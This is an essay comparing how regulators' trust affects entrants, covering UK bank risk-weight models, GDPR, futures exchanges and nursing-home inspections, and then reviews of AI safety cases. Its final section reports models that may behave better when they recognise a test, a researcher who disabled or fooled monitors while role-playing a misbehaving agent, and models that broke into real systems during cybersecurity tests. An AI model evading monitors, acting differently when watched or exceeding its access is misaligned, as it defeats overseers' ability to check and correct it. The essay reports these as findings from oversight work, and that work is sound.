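Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The first term in the square brackets estimates what share of borrowers would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The figure 0.15 reflects how much borrowers tend to get into financial trouble at the same time.

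If 1% of borrowers default in an average year, the formula gives a default rate of about 11% in the terrible year. The bank should already have covered the expected 1% through interest and provisions, which leaves 10%. If it loses a tenth of each defaulted loan, it needs capital equal to 1% of what it has lent. That equals a risk weight of 12.5%, because 8% of 12.5% is 1%.

For a £200,000 mortgage on a home worth about £364,000 (a loan-to-value of 55%), a new bank using the fixed 35% weight needs £200,000 × 35% × 8% = £5,600 of capital. If an established bank's model produces a weight of 5%, that bank needs £800 for the same loan, one-seventh as much.

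Capital costs a bank more than deposits do, because shareholders expect a higher return than savers. If the difference is six percentage points, the extra £4,800 of capital costs the new bank £288 a year, or 0.14% of the loan. The true figure is probably higher, since banks have to hold more than the minimum. If the requirement were 13% of risk-weighted assets, the extra cost would be 0.23% of the loan each year, enough to matter when borrowers choose a mortgage mainly on price.

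### What a bank has to prove

A bank's application to use its own models resembles a safety case, because the bank argues that its risk estimates are sound and the supervisor judges the argument. Detailed rules specify what the bank must submit, but no test determines the supervisor's decision in advance.

Banks with long records have a large advantage. According to the CMA, in 2015 a bank had to show that it had used advanced risk models for at least three years, and it needed two to five years of data on the relevant type of loan. The CMA expected European law to raise the data requirement to five years. The high fixed cost of building and maintaining the models also favours large banks.

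Even a bank with enough years of data may have none from a downturn. The trade association UK Finance (2025) reported that this made it hard for some smaller lenders to show how their loans would perform in one, although they had plenty of records of repossessions and losses. The PRA also expected lenders to take account of defaults in the early 1990s. However careful its managers were, a bank that opened in 2015 had no loans in the early 1990s or in 2008.

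The comparison with AI is limited because some AI safety claims are harder to check than a bank's risk model. A large mortgage lender sees thousands of defaults, so a supervisor can check the lender's predictions against what happened. A developer arguing that its model will not help anyone build a weapon has few outcomes to point to, so the supervisor's prior opinion of the firm could matter more than it does in banking.

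Approval also does not guarantee that a bank is safe. Northern Rock received it less than three months before the run on its branches.

### The new weights and the output floor

On 1 January 2027 Britain adopts most of Basel 3.1, the latest version of the international standards, and the fixed weight for a mortgage of up to 55% of the property's value falls to 20%. *Getting the balance right* (Doubleday, 2026), a submission for the Building Societies Association, compares this with the PRA's benchmark for modelled weights, which is 9.9% for a loan of 55% of the property's value. The figures for the £200,000 mortgage are as follows.

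| | Fixed weight | Modelled weight | Capital, fixed | Capital, modelled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 35% | 5% | £5,600 | £800 | £4,800 |
| New rules, same model | 20% | 5% | £3,200 | £800 | £2,400 |
| New rules, PRA benchmark | 20% | 9.9% | £3,200 | £1,584 | £1,616 |
| New rules, output floor fully applied | 20% | 14.5% | £3,200 | £2,320 | £880 |

The lower fixed weight halves the new bank's disadvantage on this loan without changing the supervisor's view of either bank. It helps new banks less when they lend to people with small deposits, because the 20% weight applies only to the part of the loan below 55% of the property's value. The rest normally has a weight of 75%, so a £200,000 loan on a £250,000 home has an average weight of about 37% and needs £5,950 of capital, slightly more than under the old rules.

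The last row of the table shows the effect of the output floor, which limits how far models can cut capital requirements. Once the floor is fully in force in 2030, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of the total under the fixed weights. For a loan with a fixed weight of 20%, this is equivalent to a minimum modelled weight of 14.5%. The PRA's *PS1/26* (2026), which contains the final rules, justified the floor partly as a way to provide "a more consistent and level playing field". It also cited the Basel Committee's earlier concern about a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk weights.

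But the floor applies to a bank's total risk-weighted assets, so its effect on mortgages depends on what else the bank does. Suppose two banks each have £100 billion of mortgages with a fixed weight of 20% and a modelled weight of 9.9%. One has no other loans. Its models give £9.9 billion of risk-weighted assets, but the floor raises this to £14.5 billion. The other also has £60 billion of company loans with a fixed weight of 100% and a modelled weight of 90%. Its models give a total of £63.9 billion, which is above its floor of £58 billion, so it keeps the full benefit of its low mortgage weights.

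A specialist mortgage lender that wins approval for its models may therefore gain less from them than a bank with a wide range of loans. Doubleday made the same complaint on behalf of building societies, which by law lend mainly on homes. British law limits this advantage for the largest groups by making them put their retail banking in a separate "ring-fenced" company, to which the floor also applies. That limit may loosen, because Woods (2026), then head of the PRA, told a House of Lords committee that regulators would review how the floor applied to ring-fenced banks.

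Two other limits can matter more than the output floor. The PRA sets a 10% minimum for a bank's average modelled mortgage weight, although individual loans can have lower weights. The largest lenders must also meet a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3.25% of their assets regardless of risk. On a £200,000 mortgage that would be £6,500, more than the new bank's £5,600 under the old rules. The ratio applies to the whole bank, so a diversified bank may meet it with capital it already needs for riskier loans. Nationwide, Britain's largest building society, holds mostly mortgages and the leverage ratio limits its lending, so lower modelled weights alone would not let it lend more.

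### Metro Bank's complaint

Metro Bank told the CMA's inquiry that it had to hold six to ten times as much capital as the largest banks against a comparable mortgage. When the inquiry ended, the bank's chief executive, Craig Donaldson, complained that the rules let large incumbents hold "up to 10 times less capital for the same loans" (Metro Bank, 2016).

The CMA published PRA figures that show when this was true by comparing the fixed risk weights for ordinary residential mortgages with the average weights from banks' models.

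| Loan-to-value | Fixed weight | Average modelled weight | Fixed ÷ modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 35% | 3.3% | 10.6 |
| 50–60% | 35% | 6.0% | 5.8 |
| 60–70% | 35% | 8.9% | 3.9 |
| 70–80% | 35% | 12.7% | 2.8 |
| 80–90% | 36% | 18.4% | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 43% | 31.4% | 1.4 |

Metro Bank's "up to 10 times" figure was accurate for the safest mortgages, but the ratio was less than three for borrowers with a 25% deposit. Fixed weights were lower than modelled ones for some riskier lending, such as British credit card debt, which had a fixed weight of 75% and an average modelled weight of 107%. The comparison also leaves out the leverage ratio and the additional capital that supervisors can require from individual banks.

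In April 2016 the CMA provisionally found that banks using fixed weights were at a competitive disadvantage in mortgages with low loan-to-value ratios. It did not decide whether this was a barrier to entry or expansion. According to the law-firm blog Regulation Tomorrow (2016), most of the inquiry group thought they needed more evidence to be confident about how much the difference affected banks' costs, but chose not to do further analysis.

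This left Metro Bank's main argument unanswered. A large difference in capital does not produce an equally large difference in costs, as the earlier calculation of 0.14% shows, and the effect depends on how much more a bank pays for capital than for deposits. But the majority did not estimate that effect. Donaldson said Metro Bank was "astonished" that the CMA had not at least recommended that the PRA look into the issue.

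One reason to keep some difference in capital requirements was that, as the CMA noted, the prospect of lower requirements encouraged smaller banks to develop better ways of measuring risk. If every bank had the same fixed weight for mortgages, lenders would also have more reason to choose riskier ones, which pay more interest but would need no more capital. These are reasons to reward good measurement, but they don't establish that a reward of seven or ten times was the right size.

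### Effects on prices and on risk

Benetton, Eckley and colleagues (2017), in *Specialisation in Mortgage Risk under Basel II*, studied British mortgages before and after banks gained the choice between fixed risk weights and weights from their own models. Compared with banks on fixed weights, banks with approved models lowered their rates on low loan-to-value mortgages relative to riskier ones. The two groups then specialised, and more of the riskier lending went to banks with less sophisticated risk management.

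That pattern is consistent with Metro Bank's complaint, and it harms safety as well as competition. The rules give new and small banks less incentive to compete for the safest borrowers, which pushes them towards riskier loans. In *Leverage Regulation and Market Structure* (2021), Benetton used a model of the British mortgage market to estimate the effect on competition, and found that the differences in capital requirements had made lending more concentrated in large banks.

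Incumbents' lower risk weights are harder to defend when their models understate risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined German banks' loans to companies and found that the estimates banks used for regulation understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the modelled approach had lower risk weights but defaulted more often. The banks also charged more interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about the extra risk. Large banks that adopted models expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that did not.

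The German study shows that supervisors can approve a detailed, data-rich argument that makes the firm that wrote it look safer than it is. Some of the advantage that large German banks gained came from understating risk, and supervisors who were more sceptical of the banks' models would have reduced that advantage. The study covers company loans, which are harder to model than mortgages, so it does not show that British mortgage weights were too low.

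### Prescribed values for mid-sized lenders

The PRA first tried to make model approval easier in 2017. According to PwC's *PRA considers fundamental changes to mortgages IRB approach for medium-sized firms* (2025), those changes had not led to any additional approvals for banks on fixed weights. In July 2025 the PRA published a discussion paper with more radical options. A&O Shearman's *UK PRA publishes discussion paper on proposed reforms to IRB approach* (2025) reported that the PRA acknowledged modelling difficulties might keep medium-sized lenders out and limit competition.

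The main option was a "foundation" approach to mortgages. A lender would still estimate how likely its borrowers were to default, but the PRA would supply the figure for how much the lender would lose if they did. *Prudential Regulation Authority unveils options to enhance competition in the mortgage market* (2025) said this would significantly reduce the modelling, time and staff a lender needed to get approval. Banks could already use a foundation approach for company loans, but not for mortgages.

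How much this would help depends on the loss given default the PRA chose, because the risk weight in the formula above is proportional to it. With a 1% probability of default, a loss of 10% gives a weight of 12.5%, and a loss of 15% gives 18.8%. At 16% the weight reaches 20%, the same as the new fixed weight for low loan-to-value mortgages, so the lender would gain nothing by modelling them. UK Finance therefore warned that the PRA had little room to set values between the existing modelled results and the new fixed weights, especially for buy-to-let mortgages and loans with high loan-to-value ratios.

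UK Finance's members included "incumbents", which it defined as lenders with model approval, and "aspirants" without it. Aspirants and most smaller lenders strongly supported the foundation approach. Several large incumbents did not think it was the best way forward, because lenders could no longer distinguish themselves by their record of recovering money. Some feared that lenders would pay less attention to why they lost money on loans, but other members answered that accounting rules and stress tests would still require lenders to model losses.

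They also disagreed about who should be eligible for the foundation approach and for how long. Smaller lenders wanted to be able to stay on it permanently, while some large ones wanted it to be a temporary step towards full modelling. Some incumbents wanted to use it for medium-sized groups of loans within a large bank. Aspirants objected that this would mostly benefit firms that already had the staff and data to build full models.

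Lenders that had already built models asked the PRA to take account of what they had spent on them. This is partly a reasonable request for stable rules, since a bank that invested in better data would be worse off if others then got the same benefit for free. But granting it could also preserve an incumbent's advantage after the reason for that advantage had gone. If prescribed values are accurate enough to keep a lender safe, it should not have to hold extra capital just because its rivals once paid more to obtain approval.

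Aspirants also asked the PRA to publish reference default rates for lenders without enough history of their own. This would address the data shortage more directly than closer contact with supervisors could, because a new lender would no longer have to reconstruct how its loans might have performed before it existed. The lender would still have to show that its borrowers resembled those in the data.

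The PRA had made no final decision by the end of November 2026. In June, Woods told the Lords committee that it planned to consult on easier access to models in the last quarter of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027. Even if the PRA adopts the foundation approach, the smallest banks will not benefit, because the discussion paper excluded firms eligible for a simpler set of capital rules that starts in January 2027. Over 65 of the roughly 80 eligible banks and building societies had chosen those rules by June. A new bank would therefore have to grow on fixed weights before it could use the prescribed values. UK Finance suggested assets of £20 billion to £100 billion as one possible definition of "medium-sized".

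Large lenders may get lower capital requirements sooner. In November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026), the Bank of England proposed lowering the average requirement for large, mainly domestic lenders from 13.6% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. It also proposed cutting the minimum leverage ratio from 3.25% to 3%, with an additional buffer of 0.25% that it could release in bad times. The Bank said it proposed the changes because existing requirements weighed more heavily on domestic lenders than on international banks. The proposals might improve competition among large banks, but they would not reduce the fixed risk weights that most new banks use.

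### Trust, data or the design of the rules

The rules determine the size of the gap. Cutting the fixed weight in the example from 35% to 20% halves the gap, even if the supervisor's view of both banks stays the same. The rules also make approval close to all or nothing. A lender with good data on defaults but too little on losses gets no credit for the part it can model well, though it would under the foundation approach.

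Data and fixed costs seem to mostly explain which banks get approval. The CMA noted that large banks may also use fixed weights when they move into types of lending where they have little history. If trust were the main factor, a large bank that supervisors knew well could expect to use models there too. Most building societies also use fixed weights, including many that are more than a century old and that supervisors have known far longer than they have known Metro Bank.

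Trust can still play some part, because the PRA has to judge whether a model is good enough. UK Finance attributed some of the difficulty to a principles-based framework combined with unclear, changing expectations and prescriptive feedback from model reviewers. This interpretive risk exists even though the area also has pages of technical rules. The PRA's feedback changed as it finished reviewing large banks' models and saw how they worked in practice, and the process became especially slow for smaller lenders that already had approval.

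Those smaller lenders do not fit the trust explanation well. If familiarity with the supervisor made approval easy, they should have had less trouble, but after years of dealing with the PRA on models they still could not predict what it would accept. According to Doubleday, in April 2026 all but one of the building societies with model approval were waiting for final approval of models that met newer requirements, and were holding extra capital in case their risk weights rose. PwC also reported that incumbents of all sizes had struggled to get their models approved again.

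Incumbents do, however, benefit from past approval. A building society with an approved model can keep using modelled weights while it waits for a decision on a new one, but an aspirant has to use fixed weights until the PRA approves its model. The same delay therefore disadvantages the aspirant more, even if the PRA is equally sceptical of both. To find out whether it is, researchers would need to compare its decisions on models of similar quality from familiar and unfamiliar lenders. The lack of new approvals since 2017 is not enough to tell, because it could reflect weak applications, missing data or a reluctance to trust newcomers.

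## Whether detailed rules treat newcomers better

The sixth premise is that a workable rules-based regime would entrench incumbents less than supervisors' judgement does. Fixed risk weights are one reason to doubt it. The regulator sets them in advance, yet they still left new banks needing far more capital than large ones for the safest mortgages. Other industries, including some that have relied on principles for decades, provide a broader test.

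### How a rulebook can favour incumbents

Suppose a detailed rulebook requires every firm to run a reporting system and hire an outside auditor, which together cost $2 million a year whatever the firm's size. An entrant with $20 million in sales spends 10% of its revenue on compliance, while an incumbent with $2 billion in sales spends 0.1%. The entrant has to charge more or earn less, even though no supervisor has exercised any discretion.

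A principle may cost the entrant less on average but expose it to more risk. Suppose each firm instead spends $500,000 a year on advice about what a principle means, and must pay $10 million to change its product if the supervisor rejects its reading. The entrant has a 10% chance of rejection each year. The incumbent's chance is only 2% because it talks to the supervisor often.

| | Entrant | Incumbent |
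|---|---|---|
| Annual sales | $20m | $2bn |
| Annual cost under the rules | $2m (10% of sales) | $2m (0.1%) |
| Average annual cost under the principle | $1.5m (7.5%) | $0.7m (0.035%) |

Here the entrant saves $500,000 a year on average under the principle, although it pays twice as much as the incumbent, whereas under the rules both would pay the same. The rules would be cheaper for the entrant only if it had more than a 15% chance of misreading the principle. But an entrant with $5 million in the bank could not survive a $10 million bill, so it might sensibly prefer to pay more for certainty.

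Rules can also favour incumbents by describing the products and methods incumbents already use, as a rule requiring reinforcement learning from human feedback would have done. Loopholes also help firms with good lawyers. *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis* (Ford, 2010) notes that sophisticated firms can "game" precise rules more easily.

Incumbents also have more influence while officials draft the rules, because a company that does not exist yet cannot comment on a draft. When the PRA asked how to make mortgage models easier to approve, lenders that already had approval asked it to consider what they had spent. However, rivals can see and answer lobbying over a published draft more easily than a private conversation between a firm and its supervisor.

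### Compliance costs by firm size

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured how much firms of different sizes spend on following regulations. They used a government survey of jobs and pay at about 1.2 million American workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They sorted 19,636 job tasks by whether they involved regulation, then estimated the share of each firm's wage bill spent on the regulatory ones. The average share was 1.34% on their narrowest definition.

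The smallest firms spent the smallest share of their wages on compliance. Fixed costs alone would have made their share the largest. The share rose with size until firms had about 500 employees, then fell. At the peak it was 47% higher than in the smallest firms and 18% higher than in the largest.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to lighter requirements for small firms, and found no evidence that weaker enforcement against those firms contributed much. Above 500 employees, fixed costs seem to matter more, because large firms can hand compliance to specialists who do it more efficiently. Specialists' share of compliance spending was nearly three times as high at firms with 5,000 employees as at firms with 50.

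Exemptions can more than offset a small firm's disadvantage, but a growing firm loses them before it is big enough to spread the costs of compliance. A company with 500 employees trying to catch up with one that has 50,000 is in the worst position.

The study is less informative about new firms because it compares firms by size rather than age, and does not separately measure the one-off costs of learning the rules, building compliance systems and establishing relationships with regulators. An entrant has to pay all of these, including the cost of becoming familiar to the supervisor. Trebbi and colleagues cite earlier research on one kind of entry, which found that air-quality regulation greatly reduced the number of new plants in New York State between 1980 and 1990.

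Their figures also combine every kind of regulation, so they cannot show whether principles or rules cost small firms more.

### Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018, combines broad principles with some specific duties. One of its main principles is that firms must limit the personal data they process. A firm that breaks the law can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide annual revenue.

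Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied how the law affected companies that provide websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using software that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which outside companies each site used.

A week after the deadline, websites were using 15% fewer of these services, and most of the drop came within two days. Websites were more likely to keep the largest providers, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook accounting for much of the increase. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of the year, but in advertising, which regulators had examined most closely, concentration was still 6.3% higher than before the law took effect.

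Websites, not supervisors, chose which providers survived. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large providers because they offered better products or seemed more likely to comply. A broad standard can therefore help established firms even if supervisors treat everyone equally, since customers who are unsure what the law requires may feel safer with a well-known supplier.

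The size of the possible fine may have added to this caution. Websites with a small share of European visitors dropped more providers than those with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this was because the maximum fine depended on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors could still face a large fine.

When regulators later enforced the rules, they did not favour the largest firms. They issued no fines over these practices until December 2020, when the French data regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. It fined the website of the newspaper *Le Figaro* €50,000 the following July. By then the industry had spent more than two years deciding for itself what compliance meant.

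*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reported a much larger effect on entry. The study examined 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the GDPR took effect, and the study concluded that the law had also caused about a third of available apps to leave.

The GDPR probably did not cause all of the one-third fall in apps on Google's store. Google was also removing outdated and low-quality apps around that time, and Apple's App Store, which the GDPR also covered, had no comparable fall. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policy changes and thought the timing did not fit, but the law alone does not easily explain why the two stores differed.

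The GDPR does seem to have hurt small firms more. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimated that it cut profits by 8% on average for firms operating in the EU, and by nearly twice as much for small technology companies. These small companies also began patenting faster, possibly because they were developing products that complied with the law.

A later review, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, found that most studies reported harm to firms, but that researchers struggled to find a suitable comparison group. None of these studies compares the GDPR with a more detailed law that protects privacy equally well, so they show that a regime with broad principles can burden small firms, but not that detailed rules would burden them less.

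### Futures exchanges under core principles

Futures exchanges are marketplaces for contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. In December 2000 Congress replaced much of the detailed regulation of American futures exchanges with a list of "core principles". One principle requires an exchange to monitor and enforce compliance with its own rules. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises the exchanges, can also write binding rules.

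Incumbents started with an advantage. According to the CFTC's *Industry Oversight*, exchanges that already had approval automatically kept it under the new law, whereas an applicant had to show that it met the principles. But the CFTC published guidance on how to meet them, and applicants could ask for a decision within 90 days. Once approved, an exchange could list a new product by certifying that the product complied with the law, without waiting for CFTC approval.

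The register in the CFTC's *Designated Contract Markets (DCM)* shows 24 new exchanges approved between December 2000 and June 2024, about one a year, compared with only about nine in the previous 25 years. Electronic trading also made exchanges cheaper to start, so the increase was not due to the principles alone. Some of the newcomers had powerful backers. CME, which runs the largest American derivatives exchange, part-owned one of them and was a partner in another.

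Approval could still be slow. Nodal Exchange, which trades electricity contracts, applied in October 2012 and waited almost a year. Five applications from 2021 to 2023 were still pending in 2025, although the law sets a 180-day review period, which the CFTC can suspend if an application is incomplete. The register lists four withdrawn applications and no refusals, so refusals are a poor measure of how many applicants failed, as with British banks.

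By 2025, 12 of the 24 newcomers had closed or gone dormant, and three of those had never traded. CME merged with the Chicago Board of Trade in 2007 and took over the New York Mercantile Exchange in 2008, according to the CFTC. Traders prefer a market where many others already trade, so a new exchange struggles to win business from an old one whatever the regulator does.

### Kalshi and the limits of discretion

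Kalshi runs a prediction market, where customers trade "event contracts" that pay out if a particular event happens. The CFTC approved Kalshi as an exchange in November 2020 but later stopped it from offering contracts on which party would control each house of Congress.

The law let the CFTC ban event contracts it judged contrary to the public interest, but only if they involved certain activities, including gaming and anything illegal under federal or state law. Kalshi withdrew an early version of its election contracts after hearing concerns about it. In June 2023 it certified a new version, according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of the Certification by KalshiEX LLC of Derivatives Contracts*. The agency began a 90-day review less than two weeks later. In a dissent published by the CFTC (2023), one commissioner wrote that Kalshi had made "good-faith efforts" to deal with the earlier concerns.

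The CFTC banned the contracts that September, finding that they involved both gaming and unlawful activity. Kalshi sued. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, a federal judge ruled in Kalshi's favour in September 2024, finding that the contracts involved neither. After its leadership changed, the CFTC dropped its appeal in 2025, and each side paid its own legal costs.

This is a clear case of interpretive risk, but weaker evidence that the CFTC distrusted Kalshi because it was new. In 2012 the agency banned similar contracts on Nadex, also because it thought they involved gaming, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Elections Betting Pays Off, For Now* recounts. Nadex had been an approved exchange since 2004. What Kalshi could sell seems to have depended more on the courts and the agency's leadership than on how well the agency knew Kalshi.

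The CFTC has since approved more newcomers. Mamudi (2026) reported Novig's approval in June in *Novig cleared to launch prediction markets with CFTC approval*. The same month, gambling and financial interests fiercely opposed the agency's first proposed rule on prediction markets (Marquez, 2026, *CFTC publishes first prediction markets rulemaking proposal as legal battles continue*). Two weeks later, Marquez (2026) reported in *Opposition from former CFTC chair Gensler and a CME lawsuit* that CME had joined the opponents of prediction markets with a lawsuit.

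In this dispute, established businesses tried to influence a rule while officials were still writing it. The dispute also counts against the idea that a regulator with discretion will always protect the firms it knows best, because the CFTC was encouraging a new kind of market over the objections of its largest exchange. On 4 December the agency approved a final rule on how it decides whether event contracts are against the public interest, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the rule will help new exchanges or the firms that opposed them.

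### Consistency in nursing-home inspections

Officials can apply detailed rules less consistently than principles, contrary to a common assumption. John Braithwaite, an Australian scholar of regulation, and his colleagues found this when they studied nursing home inspections in Australia and the United States. Australian inspectors used 31 broad standards, such as whether a home provided a "homelike" environment. American inspectors had hundreds of detailed rules but agreed with each other less often.

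One reason was that nobody could properly check hundreds of rules in a single visit. Each American inspector concentrated on some and neglected others, so two inspectors could reach different verdicts on the same home. Australian inspectors could consider every standard and discuss the difficult ones with colleagues, staff and residents. In *A Theory of Legal Certainty* (2002), Braithwaite argued that rules give more certainty when the activity is simple and stable, but principles can give more when it is complex and changing.

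Principles do not produce consistency by themselves. Montana used to require drivers to keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed, with no numerical limit. According to Ford, the state abandoned this standard in 1999 after its supreme court found it unconstitutionally vague. Black thinks certainty depends on a shared understanding of the standards, which the Australian inspectors had.

The nursing-home research weakens the first premise, that principles leave the outcome to the individual supervisor, but it does not show that inspectors treated new and established operators equally. If every inspector gave well-known operators the benefit of the doubt and marked newcomers down, their judgments would be consistent but unfair. Opinions of an operator, good or bad, might even spread faster in a close-knit group of inspectors.

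Researchers could test whether familiarity affects inspectors' marks by sending two inspectors to the same care home, one who had dealt with the operator for years and one from another region who had never heard of it. If the first regularly gave higher marks than the second to established operators but not to new ones, familiarity would be affecting the results. The first inspector might also know something relevant that the second had missed, so the researchers would need to check whose marks better predicted residents' later health.

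Consistency still has some value for entrants, because one unlucky inspection may force a newcomer with a single home to close, while an incumbent with fifty homes can absorb it.

### What matters more than the label

This evidence does not support the sixth premise as a general claim. None of these studies isolates what happens when a regulator replaces principles with equally protective rules. The number of new futures exchanges rose after Congress moved towards principles, while the GDPR's broad principles seem to have hurt small firms. Some features that both kinds of regime can have probably matter more to a newcomer than whether the regime uses principles or detailed rules.

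How a regime treats newcomers depends partly on who pays when a firm misreads the law in good faith. Kalshi lost more than a year of business from its election contracts and had to pay for a lawsuit, which a company with less money might not have survived. Black suggests that regulators issue guidance and restrain enforcement. They could also let a firm keep selling a product during a review if the possible harm is small and reversible, but that would be a poor choice for a product that could cause a disaster.

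The size of the fixed costs matters under both rules and principles. In the earlier example, if the $2 million requirement applied only to firms with sales above $100 million, the entrant would pay nothing at first and no more than 2% of its sales once the requirement applied. Several AI laws use size thresholds for a similar purpose. But a sudden jump in costs can discourage a firm from growing past the threshold, so phasing in the requirements may work better. Exempting small firms makes sense only if their products are less dangerous, which is not always true.

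When a regulator publishes the reasons for its decisions, entrants can learn some of what incumbents learn from regular contact with supervisors, and courts can check whether the regulator stayed within the law. The CFTC's written order gave the judge specific findings to examine, and the judge rejected them. The regulator may need to leave out trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it can usually explain what evidence was missing and why it mattered.

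## How a supervisor's trust enters the review of an AI safety case

Published reasons help an entrant less when the evidence behind them is secret, and frontier developers keep a lot of evidence secret. A supervisor who reviews a safety case for an AI model has to decide how much to check and how much to take on the developer's word. The second premise matters most here, because supervisors rely on their beliefs about a firm when the evidence about its product is incomplete.

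The fullest public record of such reviews comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It has reviewed several reports that Anthropic wrote on the risks of its own models. METR cannot block a release, but its reviewers, like a supervisor, have to decide whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion.

### Claims, argument and evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has the form of a safety case. Its longest part concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic concludes that misalignment poses a low risk of catastrophe, and supports this with eight main claims. One is that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to be pervasive in a model's behaviour. Another is that safeguards would probably prevent known misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

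Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely: its experience with its own earlier models, its experiments with training designed to go wrong, how it trained the current models, and its tests of how those models behave. A new developer has no earlier models, so it cannot give the first reason. Its case therefore has less support even before a reviewer forms an opinion of the company.

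Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model is severely misaligned, and each of the four grounds cuts those odds by two-thirds. With all four, the odds fall to 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. Without the experience with earlier models, they fall only to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. The true difference is probably smaller, because all four grounds depend on the same staff and methods. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its case that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, which would make experience with earlier models a poor guide.

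The evidence in a safety case is harder to judge than the argument. A reviewer can judge the argument from the document alone, by asking whether the conclusion would follow if every claim were true and whether the developer has overlooked some route to disaster.

| Claim | What a reviewer can check directly | What still rests on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Run the model on difficult tasks | Whether more time or better methods would draw out more |
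| Safeguards block dangerous requests | Send such requests | Whether the safeguards cover every product and stay switched on |
| Monitoring would catch a misbehaving model | Try to evade it from inside the company | Whether staff act on its alerts |
| Thieves could not copy the weights | Arrange test intrusions | Whether staff follow procedures every day |
| The case leaves out nothing important | Search the company's records | Whether the records are complete |
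| Findings on an earlier model still apply | Compare the two models' test results | Whether the developer has disclosed every change in training |

### Where the developer's record fills gaps

In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The test results looked consistent with the trend across earlier models, and a little further evidence from Anthropic suggested the same.

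The next assessment depended even more on the developer. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. It relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. A reviewer could compare a newcomer's first model with the trend across the industry. But if the newcomer had trained its model in an unusual way, the trend would be less useful for judging what the tests had missed.

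More testing does not always solve the problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and its main disagreement with Anthropic was that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the assessment of its alignment.

Descriptions of safeguards can also mislead. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR still thought a current model would find this very hard, because models do much of their planning in writing, and monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. A reviewer with only a written description of the monitors would not have learned how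 easily the researcher got past them, or why a model would find it harder.

Sometimes the developer does not know that a safeguard has failed. In August Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous material. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a commentary on the company's report, pointed out that the gap had lasted eleven months without Anthropic noticing. The company raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. A reviewer who trusted Anthropic's account of this safeguard during those months would have been wrong, even though Anthropic believed it too.

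The same is true of whether the evidence is complete. In July Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. Nothing in this account suggests that Anthropic had hidden the fourth incident, and the outside review helped by making the company look again.

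### The same model from two developers

Suppose an established developer and a new one submit the same model with the same safety case. The case holds only if four claims are true: the tests revealed the model's full abilities, the security and monitoring measures work as described, the confidential evidence is complete, and findings on an earlier version still apply. The supervisor requires 90% confidence in the whole case.

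The supervisor can inspect any of these claims directly, which takes three weeks per claim. If it finds no problems, it is 99% sure of the claim, whichever developer made it. Without inspection, it is 98% sure of each claim from the established developer and 90% sure of each claim from the newcomer. If the claims are independent, the supervisor multiplies its confidence levels for the four claims to get its confidence in the whole case.

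| Claims inspected | Established developer | New developer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 66% |
| Two | 94% | 79% |
| Three | 95% | 87% |
| All four | 96% | 96% |

The supervisor approves the established developer's case from the documents alone. The newcomer has to wait twelve weeks for four inspections, after which the supervisor is equally confident in both. A gap of eight percentage points on each claim becomes a gap of 26 points on the whole case, because small doubts about each claim compound over a long argument. This is a reason to expect trust to matter more in a safety case with many steps than in a single test.

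The assumption of independence exaggerates the newcomer's problem. A company that is careless about monitoring is probably careless about its records too, so the supervisor's doubts about the four claims are related. A good inspection on one claim would then make the supervisor more confident in the other three, and the newcomer might need two inspections instead of four. A bad inspection would make the supervisor more doubtful of the whole case.

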